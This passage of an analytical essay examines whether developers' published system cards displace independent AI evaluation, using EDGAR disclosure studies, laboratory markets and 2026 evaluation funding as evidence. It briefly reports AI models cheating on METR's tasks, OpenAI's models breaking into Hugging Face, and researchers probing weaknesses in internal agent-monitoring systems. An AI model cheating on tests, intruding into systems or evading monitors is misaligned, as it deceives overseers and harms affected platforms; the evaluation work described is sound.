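Most of the fall came from liquid stocks, which investors can trade in large amounts without moving the price much. Investors can hide their trades more easily in these stocks, so they gain more from private research and presumably did more of it before EDGAR. The fall was also larger in industries with many competitors, where managers probably depend more on what outsiders know. One would expect both patterns if EDGAR had displaced outside research.

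### Other reasons for the fall

A weaker response to prices doesn't prove that investors gathered less external information. They may have gathered just as much but traded on it less, as in the Goldstein and Yang model described earlier.

Prices may also have come to reflect more internal information. Suppose a manager has already acted on everything she knows, so she responds only to the external part of a change in q. At first, external information accounts for 60 of every 100 units of variation in q, and internal information for 40. EDGAR then helps investors react to internal information they used to miss, which raises the total to 158 units. External information still accounts for 60, but that is now only 38% of the total, so the measured sensitivity falls by about 37%. It falls even though nobody has done less research and a manager who can tell the two parts apart learns as much from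 the price as before.

Goldstein and colleagues repeated the test on 3,020 firms and found a smaller fall. Before EDGAR, a rise of one in q came with extra quarterly investment equal to 1.9% of a firm's property and equipment. Afterwards, the figure was 1.5%, a fall of 21%. Investment also began to respond more strongly to the firm's own cash flow. This could mean that managers had less to learn from prices, or that they paid more attention to reported profits because investors could now see them more easily.

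The result disappeared when Goldstein and colleagues allowed the sensitivity to follow a separate trend for each firm or to vary from quarter to quarter. They suggest that their statistical model may have had too many terms to estimate reliably, or that sensitivity was already falling for reasons unrelated to EDGAR. They argue against easier financing, better governance and less noisy prices as explanations, because each would have made investment more sensitive to prices.

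Even if managers did learn less, firms weren't necessarily worse off. Goldstein and colleagues found that after a firm joined EDGAR, its investment rose by 9% on average and its return on assets by about 0.2 percentage points. They attribute this to cheaper funding from shareholders and closer monitoring of managers. The gains came mainly from "value" firms, whose share prices are low relative to their accounting value, while the fall in sensitivity came from "growth" firms, whose prices depend more on future opportunities.

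### More analysts and better-informed trades

*Informing the Market* (Gao and Huang, 2018), another study of EDGAR, found that outsiders produced more information. It examined the trades of individual customers at a large discount broker and the forecasts of financial analysts. After a firm joined EDGAR, individual investors' purchases following its earnings announcements better predicted its share returns over the next year. Most of the improvement came from customers who had traded online, though they made up only 12% of the investors in the sample. This is consistent with investors learning from filings they read on the internet.

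The average firm had about 2.5 analysts, and joining EDGAR added 0.23, an increase of about 9%. Analysts' forecasts also became more accurate, and share prices reacted more strongly when analysts revised them. Gao and Huang found no similar changes when they ran the same tests on an earlier period with made-up joining dates.

These findings could be consistent with those of Bird and colleagues. An analyst who uses a filing to better forecast next year's earnings has produced information, but the firm's manager may have known most of it already. If investors studied filings more and researched competitors less, outsiders as a group would have produced more information while managers learned less from the share price.

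The studies also covered different people. Gao and Huang left out institutional investors, such as pension funds, because the available data showed their holdings only once a quarter. These investors had more to lose from EDGAR, since many had been paying for information that everyone could now get free. NBER's *Modern InfoTech and the Democratization of Security Filings*, which summarises an earlier version of Goldstein and colleagues' study, reports that institutions owned less of a firm after it joined EDGAR. This could mean that institutions also did less research, but none of these studies measured that.

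*The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry* (Gomez, 2020) found that EDGAR narrowed the information gap between managers and investors but widened the gap among investors. This could happen if everyone can get the filings but some investors are much better at interpreting them.

| Study | Change after a firm joined EDGAR | What the change may show |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | Investment-q sensitivity fell by 36.9% | How much managers learn from prices |
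| Goldstein and colleagues | Investment-q sensitivity fell by 21% | How much managers learn from prices |
| Gao and Huang | Firms gained about 9% more analysts, whose forecasts improved | How much information outsiders produce, whether or not managers know it |
| Gomez | The gap between managers and investors narrowed, but the gap among investors widened | How unevenly people share information |

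Research on other kinds of disclosure is just as divided. Aoyagi lists five studies whose results fit crowding out and four with contrary findings.

### Firms that could stay silent

Publication can also change what other organisations publish. German law requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements, but the authorities didn't enforce this effectively until 2007. Unlimited-liability firms had no such duty. In *When you talk, I remain silent*, Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021) studied the database of Germany's largest corporate credit bureau before and after enforcement began. Afterwards, it held about 68% more statements from limited-liability companies and about 43% fewer from unlimited-liability firms.

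The bureau partly made up for missing statements by estimating a firm's sales, assets or number of employees from the figures of other firms in the same industry. More statements from regulated firms therefore gave it less reason to ask unregulated firms for theirs. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that another change around 2007 could explain the fall.

They also compared companies just above and below a size threshold, since the larger ones had to publish much more. They measured the length of each firm's filings relative to how often people clicked on them. Their benchmark for what firms would publish voluntarily was much larger companies, which probably published more than the law required. Companies just above the threshold published about 65% more than this benchmark implied, and those just below it published about 35% less.

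Suppose each group would have published 100 pages voluntarily. With the rule, the regulated firms publish 165 pages and the others publish 65, so the total rises from 200 to 230. The 35 pages lost from the other firms offset more than half of the 65 gained from the regulated ones. The gap between the two groups was wider in industries where firms tend to do well or badly together, which fits the idea that readers can use one firm's accounts to judge another.

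The credit bureau moved towards firms with public statements because their statements had become cheaper to collect, whereas the evaluator in the browser and hospital example moved to the question the developer hadn't covered. AI evaluators could do either. If they follow the bureau, they may spend more time on models with detailed system cards and free tools, and less on models from developers that publish little.

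### Buying signals in a laboratory

Economists can count how much private information people gather in a laboratory, whereas in real markets they have to infer it. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) had 118 students trade an asset that was equally likely to pay 10 units of experimental money or nothing. Markets lasted three minutes and normally had 15 traders. At any time, a trader could pay 4 units for a private signal that was correct 80% of the time.

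In some markets, every trader also saw a free public signal, which was right either 80% or 70% of the time. In other markets, every trader received the same free signal but didn't know that the rest had received it too. The experimenters ran 20 markets of each kind. The table shows how many private signals traders bought and how close prices came to the true payoff.

| Free signal | Private signals bought | Accuracy of prices |
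|---|---|---|
| None | Most | Almost 90% |
| Public, right 80% of the time | Fewer | About 70% |
| Public, right 70% of the time | Fewer still | About 80% |
| Same for everyone, but traders don't know this | Fewest | Similar to no free signal |

All three free signals reduced purchases of private signals, as the basic model predicts. But the less reliable public signal reduced them more than the more reliable one did, which the model doesn't predict. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues suggest that traders bought signals partly to know things that others didn't.

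Traders bought the fewest signals when they didn't know that they shared a free one, but prices were still about as accurate as with no free signal, so accuracy didn't depend only on how many signals they bought. Prices were least accurate when everyone knew that everyone else had seen the more reliable signal. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that traders gave too much weight to a signal they knew was public. This behavior resembles the effect of wanting to match others in Morris and Shin's model, but the experimenters didn't pay anyone for matching.

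Crowding out did little harm in this experiment because the traders had more information than they needed. If 15 traders buy one signal each, the majority of the signals will be right 99.6% of the time. If purchases fall by 40%, to nine signals, the majority will still be right 98% of the time. With only five traders, the same 40% fall, to three signals, lowers the figure from 94% to 90%.

In Ruiz-Buforn, Alfarano and Morone's *Welfare effects of public information in a laboratory financial market*, traders as a group made more money when they had a public signal because they spent less on private signals. Nobody outside the experiment relied on the prices, so this doesn't show that the public would benefit from the same saving.

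Crowding out in the laboratory doesn't always carry over to real markets. In *Central bank communication and crowding out of private information*, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz tested the effect of central bank announcements in another experimental market. They found that traders bought less private information, and that the market's predictions got worse where purchases fell fastest. But *Central bank transparency, private information and the predictability* compares 24 countries and finds that interest rate forecasts were more accurate where central banks were more open. Announcements may still have displaced some private research in those countries, but if so, forecasters seem to have gained more than they lost.

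### Investors and AI evaluators

AI developers can learn from outside evaluators, as managers may learn from share prices. For example, Anthropic used AISI's work on Petri to make its simulations more realistic. Evaluators can also explain exactly what they found, whereas managers have to guess why their firm's share price moved.

A system card gives outsiders some of what the developer already knows. If evaluators spend their time re-running the developer's tests, the public may learn how far to trust the card, but the developer may learn little. The developer would probably learn more from a test it hadn't thought of or couldn't run. Publishing could therefore leave the public better informed while developers learn less from outsiders, much as Bird and colleagues believe happened with EDGAR.

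However, evaluators usually have no trading profit to lose when information becomes public. A 36.9% fall in how strongly firms respond to share prices is therefore no basis for estimating how many weeks of AI testing a system card would displace.

There are also far fewer evaluators than investors. If one investor stops studying a company, others may still find what she would have found. But there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, so if one decides not to test a model, there may be nobody checking a particular risk. Crowding out could therefore matter a lot in evaluation, even though it hardly mattered among 15 traders.

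Anyone can research a listed company without its managers' approval, but evaluators often need the developer's permission to test a model. If nobody tests a capability after a system card comes out, evaluators may have decided that the card's results were sufficient, or the developer may have refused them the access they needed.

EDGAR's effects are easier to study because the SEC decided when each firm would join. AI developers choose what to publish and when, and they may publish more about models they consider especially dangerous. Outsiders would probably want to test those models more anyway, so comparing models with long and short system cards could make publication appear to encourage testing even if it has no effect. A law that phased in reporting requirements would allow a fairer comparison, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, compared with the 3,020 firms in Goldstein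 and colleagues' sample.

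## What the record of AI evaluation shows

Economists who studied EDGAR had dates, filings and share prices for thousands of firms. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI evaluation, and the best substitute covers the social effects of AI. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources published later, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. They scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects, from bias to the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content.

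A report scored 0 if it left a subject out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Sixteen volunteers scored the reports, and when two of them rated the same item independently, they gave the same score 85% of the time. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

These averages aren't directly comparable, because developers get a zero for any subject they ignore, while outsiders who ignore it are left out of the data. The release reports alone average about 0.56, and roughly two thirds of their scores are zeros. Without the zeros, the average is about 1.7, which closes half the gap. The choice of sources may explain some of the rest. Reuel and colleagues included outside papers only if they were peer-reviewed, and reviewers usually insist on a full description of the method. The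 scale also measures only detail, so a badly designed test can score 3.

### Bias and moderation labour

The table compares how often developers left each subject out with how many results outsiders produced on it. An outside result is one source's finding about one model, so a leaderboard of fifty models counts as fifty results.

| Subject | Release reports that leave it out | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
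| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Two thirds of the release reports include no bias evaluations, but outsiders have produced 465 results on bias. This fits the idea that outside tests substitute for a developer's own. An evaluator's first week of work adds the most where nobody has published anything. Bias is also easy to test from outside, because anyone with access to a model can compare how it describes nurses and engineers.

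Almost all the reports also leave out moderation labour, and outsiders have produced no research on it. They cannot find out how many people labelled a model's training data, or what those people earned, by questioning the model. The developer's figures and outside research are complements here, like the published score and the memory check in the earlier example, so outsiders might start studying moderation labour if developers released figures on pay and staffing.

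Environmental costs are somewhere in between, because outsiders can estimate them only if they know how much computing a developer used and where. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed complained that some computing providers won't even disclose the zip code of their data centre.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Four of the subjects can be tested just by using a model: sensitive content, unequal performance, bias and privacy. Among these, outsiders have produced the most results on the subject that developers cover best and the fewest on the one they cover worst. This suggests that some subjects attract everybody, rather than that outsiders mainly fill the gaps developers leave. An employee of a start-up told the interviewers that sensitive content gets more attention because people know more about how to measure it.

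Developers also have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to outside tests. One company employee said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate, and another called the environment a touchy subject. There were only ten interviews, though, with people Reuel and colleagues found through their own contacts. The interview guide also called for showing people the charts before asking what had caused the trends, so their answers explain a pattern they had just seen.

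Popularity and access also affect how much outsiders test a model. Google's release reports averaged 2.0 on sensitive content and Alibaba's 0.4, but outsiders produced about as many results on Google's models (127) as on Alibaba's (134). All ten of Alibaba's models in the sample had publicly downloadable weights, compared with six of Google's fifteen. Outsiders can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission.

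The zero for moderation labour may partly reflect how Reuel and colleagues searched. They looked for evaluations of particular models, so they could easily have missed a study of data workers that didn't link the workers to a specific model. They also left out the reports that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI produced in cooperation with developers, because those deal with subjects such as biosecurity. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the dangerous capabilities that take up so much space in system cards.

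Changes over time would be better evidence than differences between subjects. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. If outside tests substitute for a developer's own, outsiders should have tested Meta's later models for bias more than they otherwise would have. Reuel and colleagues have published their data, so someone could compare Meta with developers whose reporting didn't change. Even that comparison could mislead, because interest in Meta's models may have changed over the same period for other reasons.

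### Evaluations that system cards cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, an average of nearly five per card, compared with about two from outsiders. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

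These figures measure how much outside work developers cite, which may be very different from how much is done. A developer finishes its system card before outsiders can respond to it, so the card can't include any testing it later prompts or discourages. If every evaluator had abandoned its plans after reading these 75 cards, the internal share would still be 68%. The count also gives an afternoon with a public benchmark the same weight as months of work on new tasks. It covers only the connections that evaluators and funders disclose.

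Developers also decide when to bring in outside evaluators, partly based on their own results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to work with outside evaluators, "when available and feasible", if the company decides that a release needs deeper testing, for example because of its own capability test results. A worrying result can therefore lead to both a longer system card and more outside tests.

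Suppose a worrying model would normally get five outside tests and an ordinary model would get one. Suppose also that developers write long cards only for worrying models, and that each long card displaces one outside test. Models with long cards would then get four tests, and models with short cards would get one. Detailed reporting would appear to add three tests per model, even though it removed one.

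### Money, staff and testing time

The basic model assumes that evaluators can do as much testing as they think worthwhile. Evaluators used to lack the money for that, and some still do, but a few now have much more funding. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still seeking funds for all three of its main lines of work. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The comparison may exaggerate the increase, because donors can spread a commitment over several years.

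Other evaluators have grown too. Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do industry-specific work, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Epoch AI's *Support us* page listed $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025.

Independent testers need time to hire staff even when they have funding. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and developers can outbid it for staff. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor in those subjects. High pay and inside access presumably attract safety testers as well.

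Evaluators cannot buy more time to test a model before its release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio narrowed its assessment of Astra because it had so little time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now have days instead of weeks. They often share a single, capped connection to the model, so one evaluator's tests can use up another's allowance.

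After a model's release, an evaluator can test the public version for as long as it likes, but it may need special access to test anything more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that most outside evaluations have never reached a developer's live internal systems. Sometimes there is no public version to test. According to reports that Hashim summarises, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and the government approved customers one by one. An evaluator without approval couldn't have tested the model then, even if it doubted OpenAI's own results.

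Developers' goodwill matters even to evaluators that take no money from them. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because developers grant that access voluntarily.

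Evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff feel free to tell them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

An evaluator with only a few days for testing will probably use them all, whether or not it has seen a report. More funding may ease that limit, and reports could then displace more testing. In the earlier example, the evaluator had staff for only one unit of testing, so a report of precision 2 displaced nothing and raised total precision from 2 to 4. If that evaluator hires enough staff for four units, the same report displaces two of them, and total precision is 5 with or without the report. The public then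 knows more than it did before the hiring, but the report no longer adds to what it knows.

Some tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

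A much smaller version of the test might not be worth building, so the evaluator's choice is close to all-or-nothing. A developer that had already tested the same capability for its own purposes could publish a figure at very little extra cost. An evaluator that had not yet bought the flaws for its test would then have a strong reason not to buy them, so a moderately good report from the developer could leave the public knowing less.

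### Growth in reports and evaluators

Developers now publish long risk reports as well as system cards, and outside evaluators are raising more money than ever. The same events can cause both, so the two trends do not show that publication encourages outside testing. CNBC describes evaluation as a sleepy corner of the industry until about August 2026. Since then, OpenAI has had to explain how its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. The largest US developers have also signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Alarm about AI would increase demand for both outside testing and developers' own reports.

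METR's six months of fundraising began around February, so donors probably committed much of that money before the Hugging Face attack in July. They may have been responding to earlier reports, to the models' growing abilities or to METR's own work.

Published evaluations can also crowd out independent testing even while it grows. Suppose outsiders did 100 weeks of testing last year and 300 this year, but would have done 400 this year if developers had published nothing. Publication then reduced this year's testing by a quarter, even though testing tripled. Nobody can observe how much testing would have happened without publication.

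Reporting trends also differ by subject. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reports on environmental impact and bias had become less detailed over time. New funding for evaluators doesn't necessarily lead to more tests of what system cards leave out. Anthropic, for instance, is paying for staff from the consulting firm Accenture to test its safeguards from inside the company.

### What METR added

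METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an outside test can be useful without producing a single estimate. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

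The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheated task as a failure may underrate a model that could have done it honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. More runs would reduce the random error in each estimate but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. METR's main contribution was to show how uncertain Sol's time horizon was. A developer's report that gave only one of the three figures would have hidden this uncertainty, even if the developer had run its tests carefully.

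Better access can make outside conclusions firmer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a project in which broad analysis and deep access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. For the risk of misaligned models, METR concluded that assessing a company at regular intervals looked more promising than assessing each model on its public release. If evaluators adopt this approach, they will do fewer tests around each release, and someone counting those tests could mistake the change for crowding out.

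Unexpected work can have the same effect. In August two METR employees and a contractor investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. A system card published before the attack couldn't have answered their questions. But METR has fewer than 50 staff, so an investigation like this may well delay its tests of new models.

### An experiment on publication

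New laws could provide a comparison like the one EDGAR provided, but only if they changed what developers publish without directly changing outside testing. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers both to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor every year, so if outside testing rose after it took effect, nobody could tell how much of the rise came from publication. Future state laws may not help either. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to publish tests or get independent evaluations.

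An experiment would give a clearer answer. Before testing a new model, a developer would list the questions it planned to test and promise to publish every result. A computer would then randomly select which results to publish on release day and which to publish eight weeks later. Evaluators would give their testing plans to a neutral party before the release and record how many weeks they spent on each question.

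Before seeing the results, the developer would have to exempt any subject too dangerous for a delay, such as help with biological weapons. Exempting individual results afterwards would put the most worrying ones in the early group. These exemptions would remove some of the most important questions from the experiment.

Within one release, comparing questions whose results are published early with those whose results are delayed would exaggerate the effect if evaluators moved testing from one group to the other. In the browser and hospital example, evaluators moved one week of testing from browsers to hospitals because of the browser report. Total testing didn't change, but the comparison would show a difference of two weeks, although browser testing fell by only one. The experiment therefore also needs some releases in which the developer delays all the results, to show what evaluators do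 without them.

A common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each group is

16 × (typical spread / change to detect)²

If outside testing typically varies by three weeks from one question to the next, detecting a change of one week requires 144 questions in each group. With 20 questions per release, half of them delayed, that takes about 15 releases, or more if testing on different questions in a release tends to rise and fall together. If total testing varies by 20 weeks from one release to the next, detecting a change of five weeks requires 256 releases in each group, more than three times the number of system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*. The experiment could show fairly quickly whether evaluators change what they test, but it might never show whether they test less overall.

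A smaller experiment could use evaluators that already test models before release. For each model, the developer would show its draft results to half of them, chosen at random, and withhold them from the others until they had finished testing. Each evaluator would see the draft for some models but not for others, so its work with the draft could be compared with its work without it. If the time the same evaluator spends on a model typically varies by two weeks, 30 evaluators and four releases would be enough to detect a change of about one week. Those 30 evaluators would make up much of the field. The experiment would also show whether evaluators who had seen the developer's results published results closer to them.

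The number of weeks spent on outside testing would still not show whether the public was better informed. To find out, the organisers could commission a much more thorough test of a few questions some months later and treat its results as the best available answers. They could ask one panel of readers to estimate those answers from everything public eight weeks after release, just before the delayed results came out, and measure the readers' errors. A report that reduced outside testing but also reduced those errors would have left readers better informed.

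In the smaller experiment, the developer would also have to give both groups the same access and let them test for as long as they wanted. If both groups were given only four days, they would probably use all four, and the experiment would show no effect on effort even if the draft had changed how much testing they wanted to do.

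## Choosing what to publish, when and to whom

A developer that wants outsiders to keep testing its models can choose which parts of its evidence to release instead of publishing less overall, because some parts should discourage outside tests much more than others. The effects in the table follow from the models discussed earlier, but nobody has measured them in AI.

| What the developer publishes | Premise it bears on | Likely effect on outside testing | Main cost or risk |
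|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | The report answers the evaluator's question | Displaces tests that seem to cover the same ground | Readers can't tell how far to trust it |
| Methods | The evaluator judges the report's reliability correctly | More testing after a weak result, less after a strong one | Outsiders may copy the method's faults |
| Tools | The evaluator's errors are independent | Cheaper tests that may share errors | Upkeep, and misuse of attack software |
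| Transcripts | The evaluator judges the report's reliability correctly | More checks that don't require running the model | Leaked test items and private data |
| List of tests not run | The report answers the evaluator's question | Moves effort to the gaps | Shows attackers where the developer hasn't looked |

Publishing a headline score takes almost no work, because the developer already has it. It is also the type of disclosure most likely to lead evaluators to skip a useful test, because those who see only the score may think the developer tested a broader question than it did.

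To decide how far to trust a score, evaluators need to know the harness, the number of runs, any tasks the developer left out and the exact version of the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could give evaluators one version and sell another. An arbitrary identifier for each version would help expose a switch without revealing how the model works.

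Publishing methods may reduce outside testing. This is sometimes appropriate, because an evaluator that can tell from the methods that a reported figure is sound doesn't have to spend weeks confirming it.

Even a long report can leave out much of what outsiders need. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought an internal survey about use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section also relied on unpublished tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but most readers had only Anthropic's summary.

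Tools make testing cheaper, and better access can too. For example, Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words needs fewer runs to get an equally precise result.

Transcripts are records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Outsiders can use them to check the developer's interpretation, but there may be far too many to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

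A random sample of transcripts would be easier to interpret than one the developer picked by hand, because readers could calculate how likely it was to include a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, 300 randomly chosen transcripts have a 95% chance of including at least one example, compared with 63% for 100.

A list of the tests a developer didn't run is short and easy to write. With it, readers don't have to wonder whether a missing result means the developer ran the test and hid the outcome. A developer could leave an embarrassing subject off its own list, though, so outsiders should probably decide what belongs on it. Entries can name broad subjects, such as attacks on hospital networks, without pointing attackers to a specific weakness.

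### Keeping test items private

Publishing too much detail can spoil a test for the next model. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks it has never seen and every task it has memorised. If a fifth of the tasks leak into its training data, its score rises from 60% to 68% without any improvement in skill.

Outside evaluators have the same worry about developers. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators usually reach a proprietary model through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could record the test items and train on them. Evaluators may also want to hide their scoring methods, in case developers tailor models to those methods. A common compromise is to publish a few sample items and keep the rest private.

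Private items don't necessarily make scores more informative. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six developers competing for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Each developer's model had abilities in six areas, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. The simulation ended with 13 benchmarks. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and a regulator in one version, and simple rules made them in a second.

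Dave and colleagues compared each published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When they replaced public benchmarks with private ones, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten pairs of runs with language models. In the rule-based version, the gap narrowed on nine and widened on four.

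The gaps changed because the private items tested a different mix of skills. Suppose a model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. It would score 60.5 on a public clinical benchmark that gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning the rest, and 65 on a private version that weights them equally. The model is no more useful to doctors in the second case, so if the public score already overstated its usefulness, the private score overstates it more. When Dave and colleagues gave the private items the same mix of skills as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

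They call the simulation a hypothesis generator, and it should be read as one. They chose by hand how the mix of skills would shift, and the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based version when it started with different benchmarks. They also left out developers' internal evaluations, so the simulation can't show whether publishing those evaluations crowds out other tests. It does suggest that switching to private items could favour models with particular strengths. An evaluator could check this by running several models on both versions before switching.

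### Recording results before reading the report

Outside evaluators could avoid drifting towards a developer's figure by recording their own results before they see it. They could give a sealed copy to a neutral party, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would expose any later change. The developer should seal its results too, or it could adjust them after seeing the outsiders'. (Sealing doesn't help with correlated errors if both teams use the same method.)

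The drawback is that an evaluator that hasn't seen the report can't direct its effort to what the report leaves out. In the earlier example, an evaluator had four weeks to divide between browsers and hospitals, and the developer published browser results with a precision of 2. The table compares several ways to do the work. "Drift" means that the evaluator's browser figure moves 41% of the way to the developer's, as the estate agents' valuations moved towards the listing price, and that readers don't allow for this.

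| Approach | Weeks on browsers | Weeks on hospitals | Summed error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the tests, then read the report | 2 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Read the report first, with drift | 1 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Read the report first, without drift | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Test each for a week, seal the results, read the report, then test hospitals | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |

Finishing all the tests first does slightly more harm here than drift, which would have to reach about 60% to do more harm than the lost targeting. The evaluator can avoid both problems by splitting its work into two stages. It gets an independent browser result in the first stage and still has two weeks to spend on the gap in the developer's report.

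Two stages work well in this example because the evaluator would have spent a week on browsers anyway. If the developer had published much better browser results, part of that week would have been wasted. An evaluator that needs months to build a hospital test also can't wait for the report before starting.

Sealing protects an evaluator's independence, but it doesn't give the evaluator more reason to test. A funder, a contract or a law would have to commit the evaluator to testing in advance.

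Testing a model before reading its system card is also hard to arrange once the model is out, because the card is public by then. An evaluator without early access could still keep its testers from reading the card until they finish, while another staff member reads it and plans the second stage.

Developers may also want to delay publication after the outside tests. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay keeps attackers from learning about a weakness while they can still exploit it. But until the outside results are published, readers have to rely on the developer's own report, so a fixed deadline seems better than letting the developer decide when the delay ends.

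### Showing evidence only to evaluators

Developers can also give evidence to outside evaluators without publishing it. In the stock market, a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, has restricted a similar kind of disclosure since 2000 by barring companies from telling selected investors important news without telling everyone else. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) asked whether such private disclosure could sometimes make share prices more informative in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*.

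In their model, a firm has an imperfect estimate of its own value. A trader who pays to become an expert can work out part of the error in that estimate, much as an evaluator could work out how much of Astra's ExploitBench score came from memory. The firm can publish its estimate, give it only to experts, or give it to anyone who pays the cost of access.

Who receives a firm's estimate can affect how much a trader will pay to become an expert. As a simplified example, suppose the estimate is worth 3 to an ordinary trader and 5 to an expert. If the firm publishes it, becoming an expert adds 2, so a trader will pay up to 2 for the training. If the firm tells only experts and access costs 1, becoming an expert brings in 5 − 1, so she will pay up to 4. But if access costs 3.5, she will pay only up to 1.5, less than if the firm had published.

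Jorgensen and colleagues find that when access is cheap enough, telling only experts makes prices more informative than publication does, because it leads more traders to become experts. When access is expensive, publication makes prices more informative. Letting anyone pay for access is never the most informative policy. If the number of experts is fixed, publication always is.

Part of this may apply to AI. An evaluator might train staff to read a developer's internal logs if it were one of the few organisations allowed to see them. But evaluators who want the public to be well informed gain little from keeping others out. And because no share price reflects what they learn, the public gains nothing until they publish.

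Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that firms publish information anyone can understand and consider private disclosure for information that takes expertise to interpret. A developer could publish its scores, methods and list of untested subjects, and share the raw logs and security details privately with evaluators. The evaluators would need the right to publish their conclusions, or the private evidence would be of little use to anyone else.

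### Embedded assessments during 2026

Embedded assessments give outsiders the most private evidence. In the first, at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found new weaknesses there too. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in live use, but they hadn't checked the fixes. An outsider with only a system card could hardly have found such weaknesses, so ordinary testing would probably have missed what these exercises found.

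The two organisations also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but allowed two more visits, which gave the team time to ask further questions.

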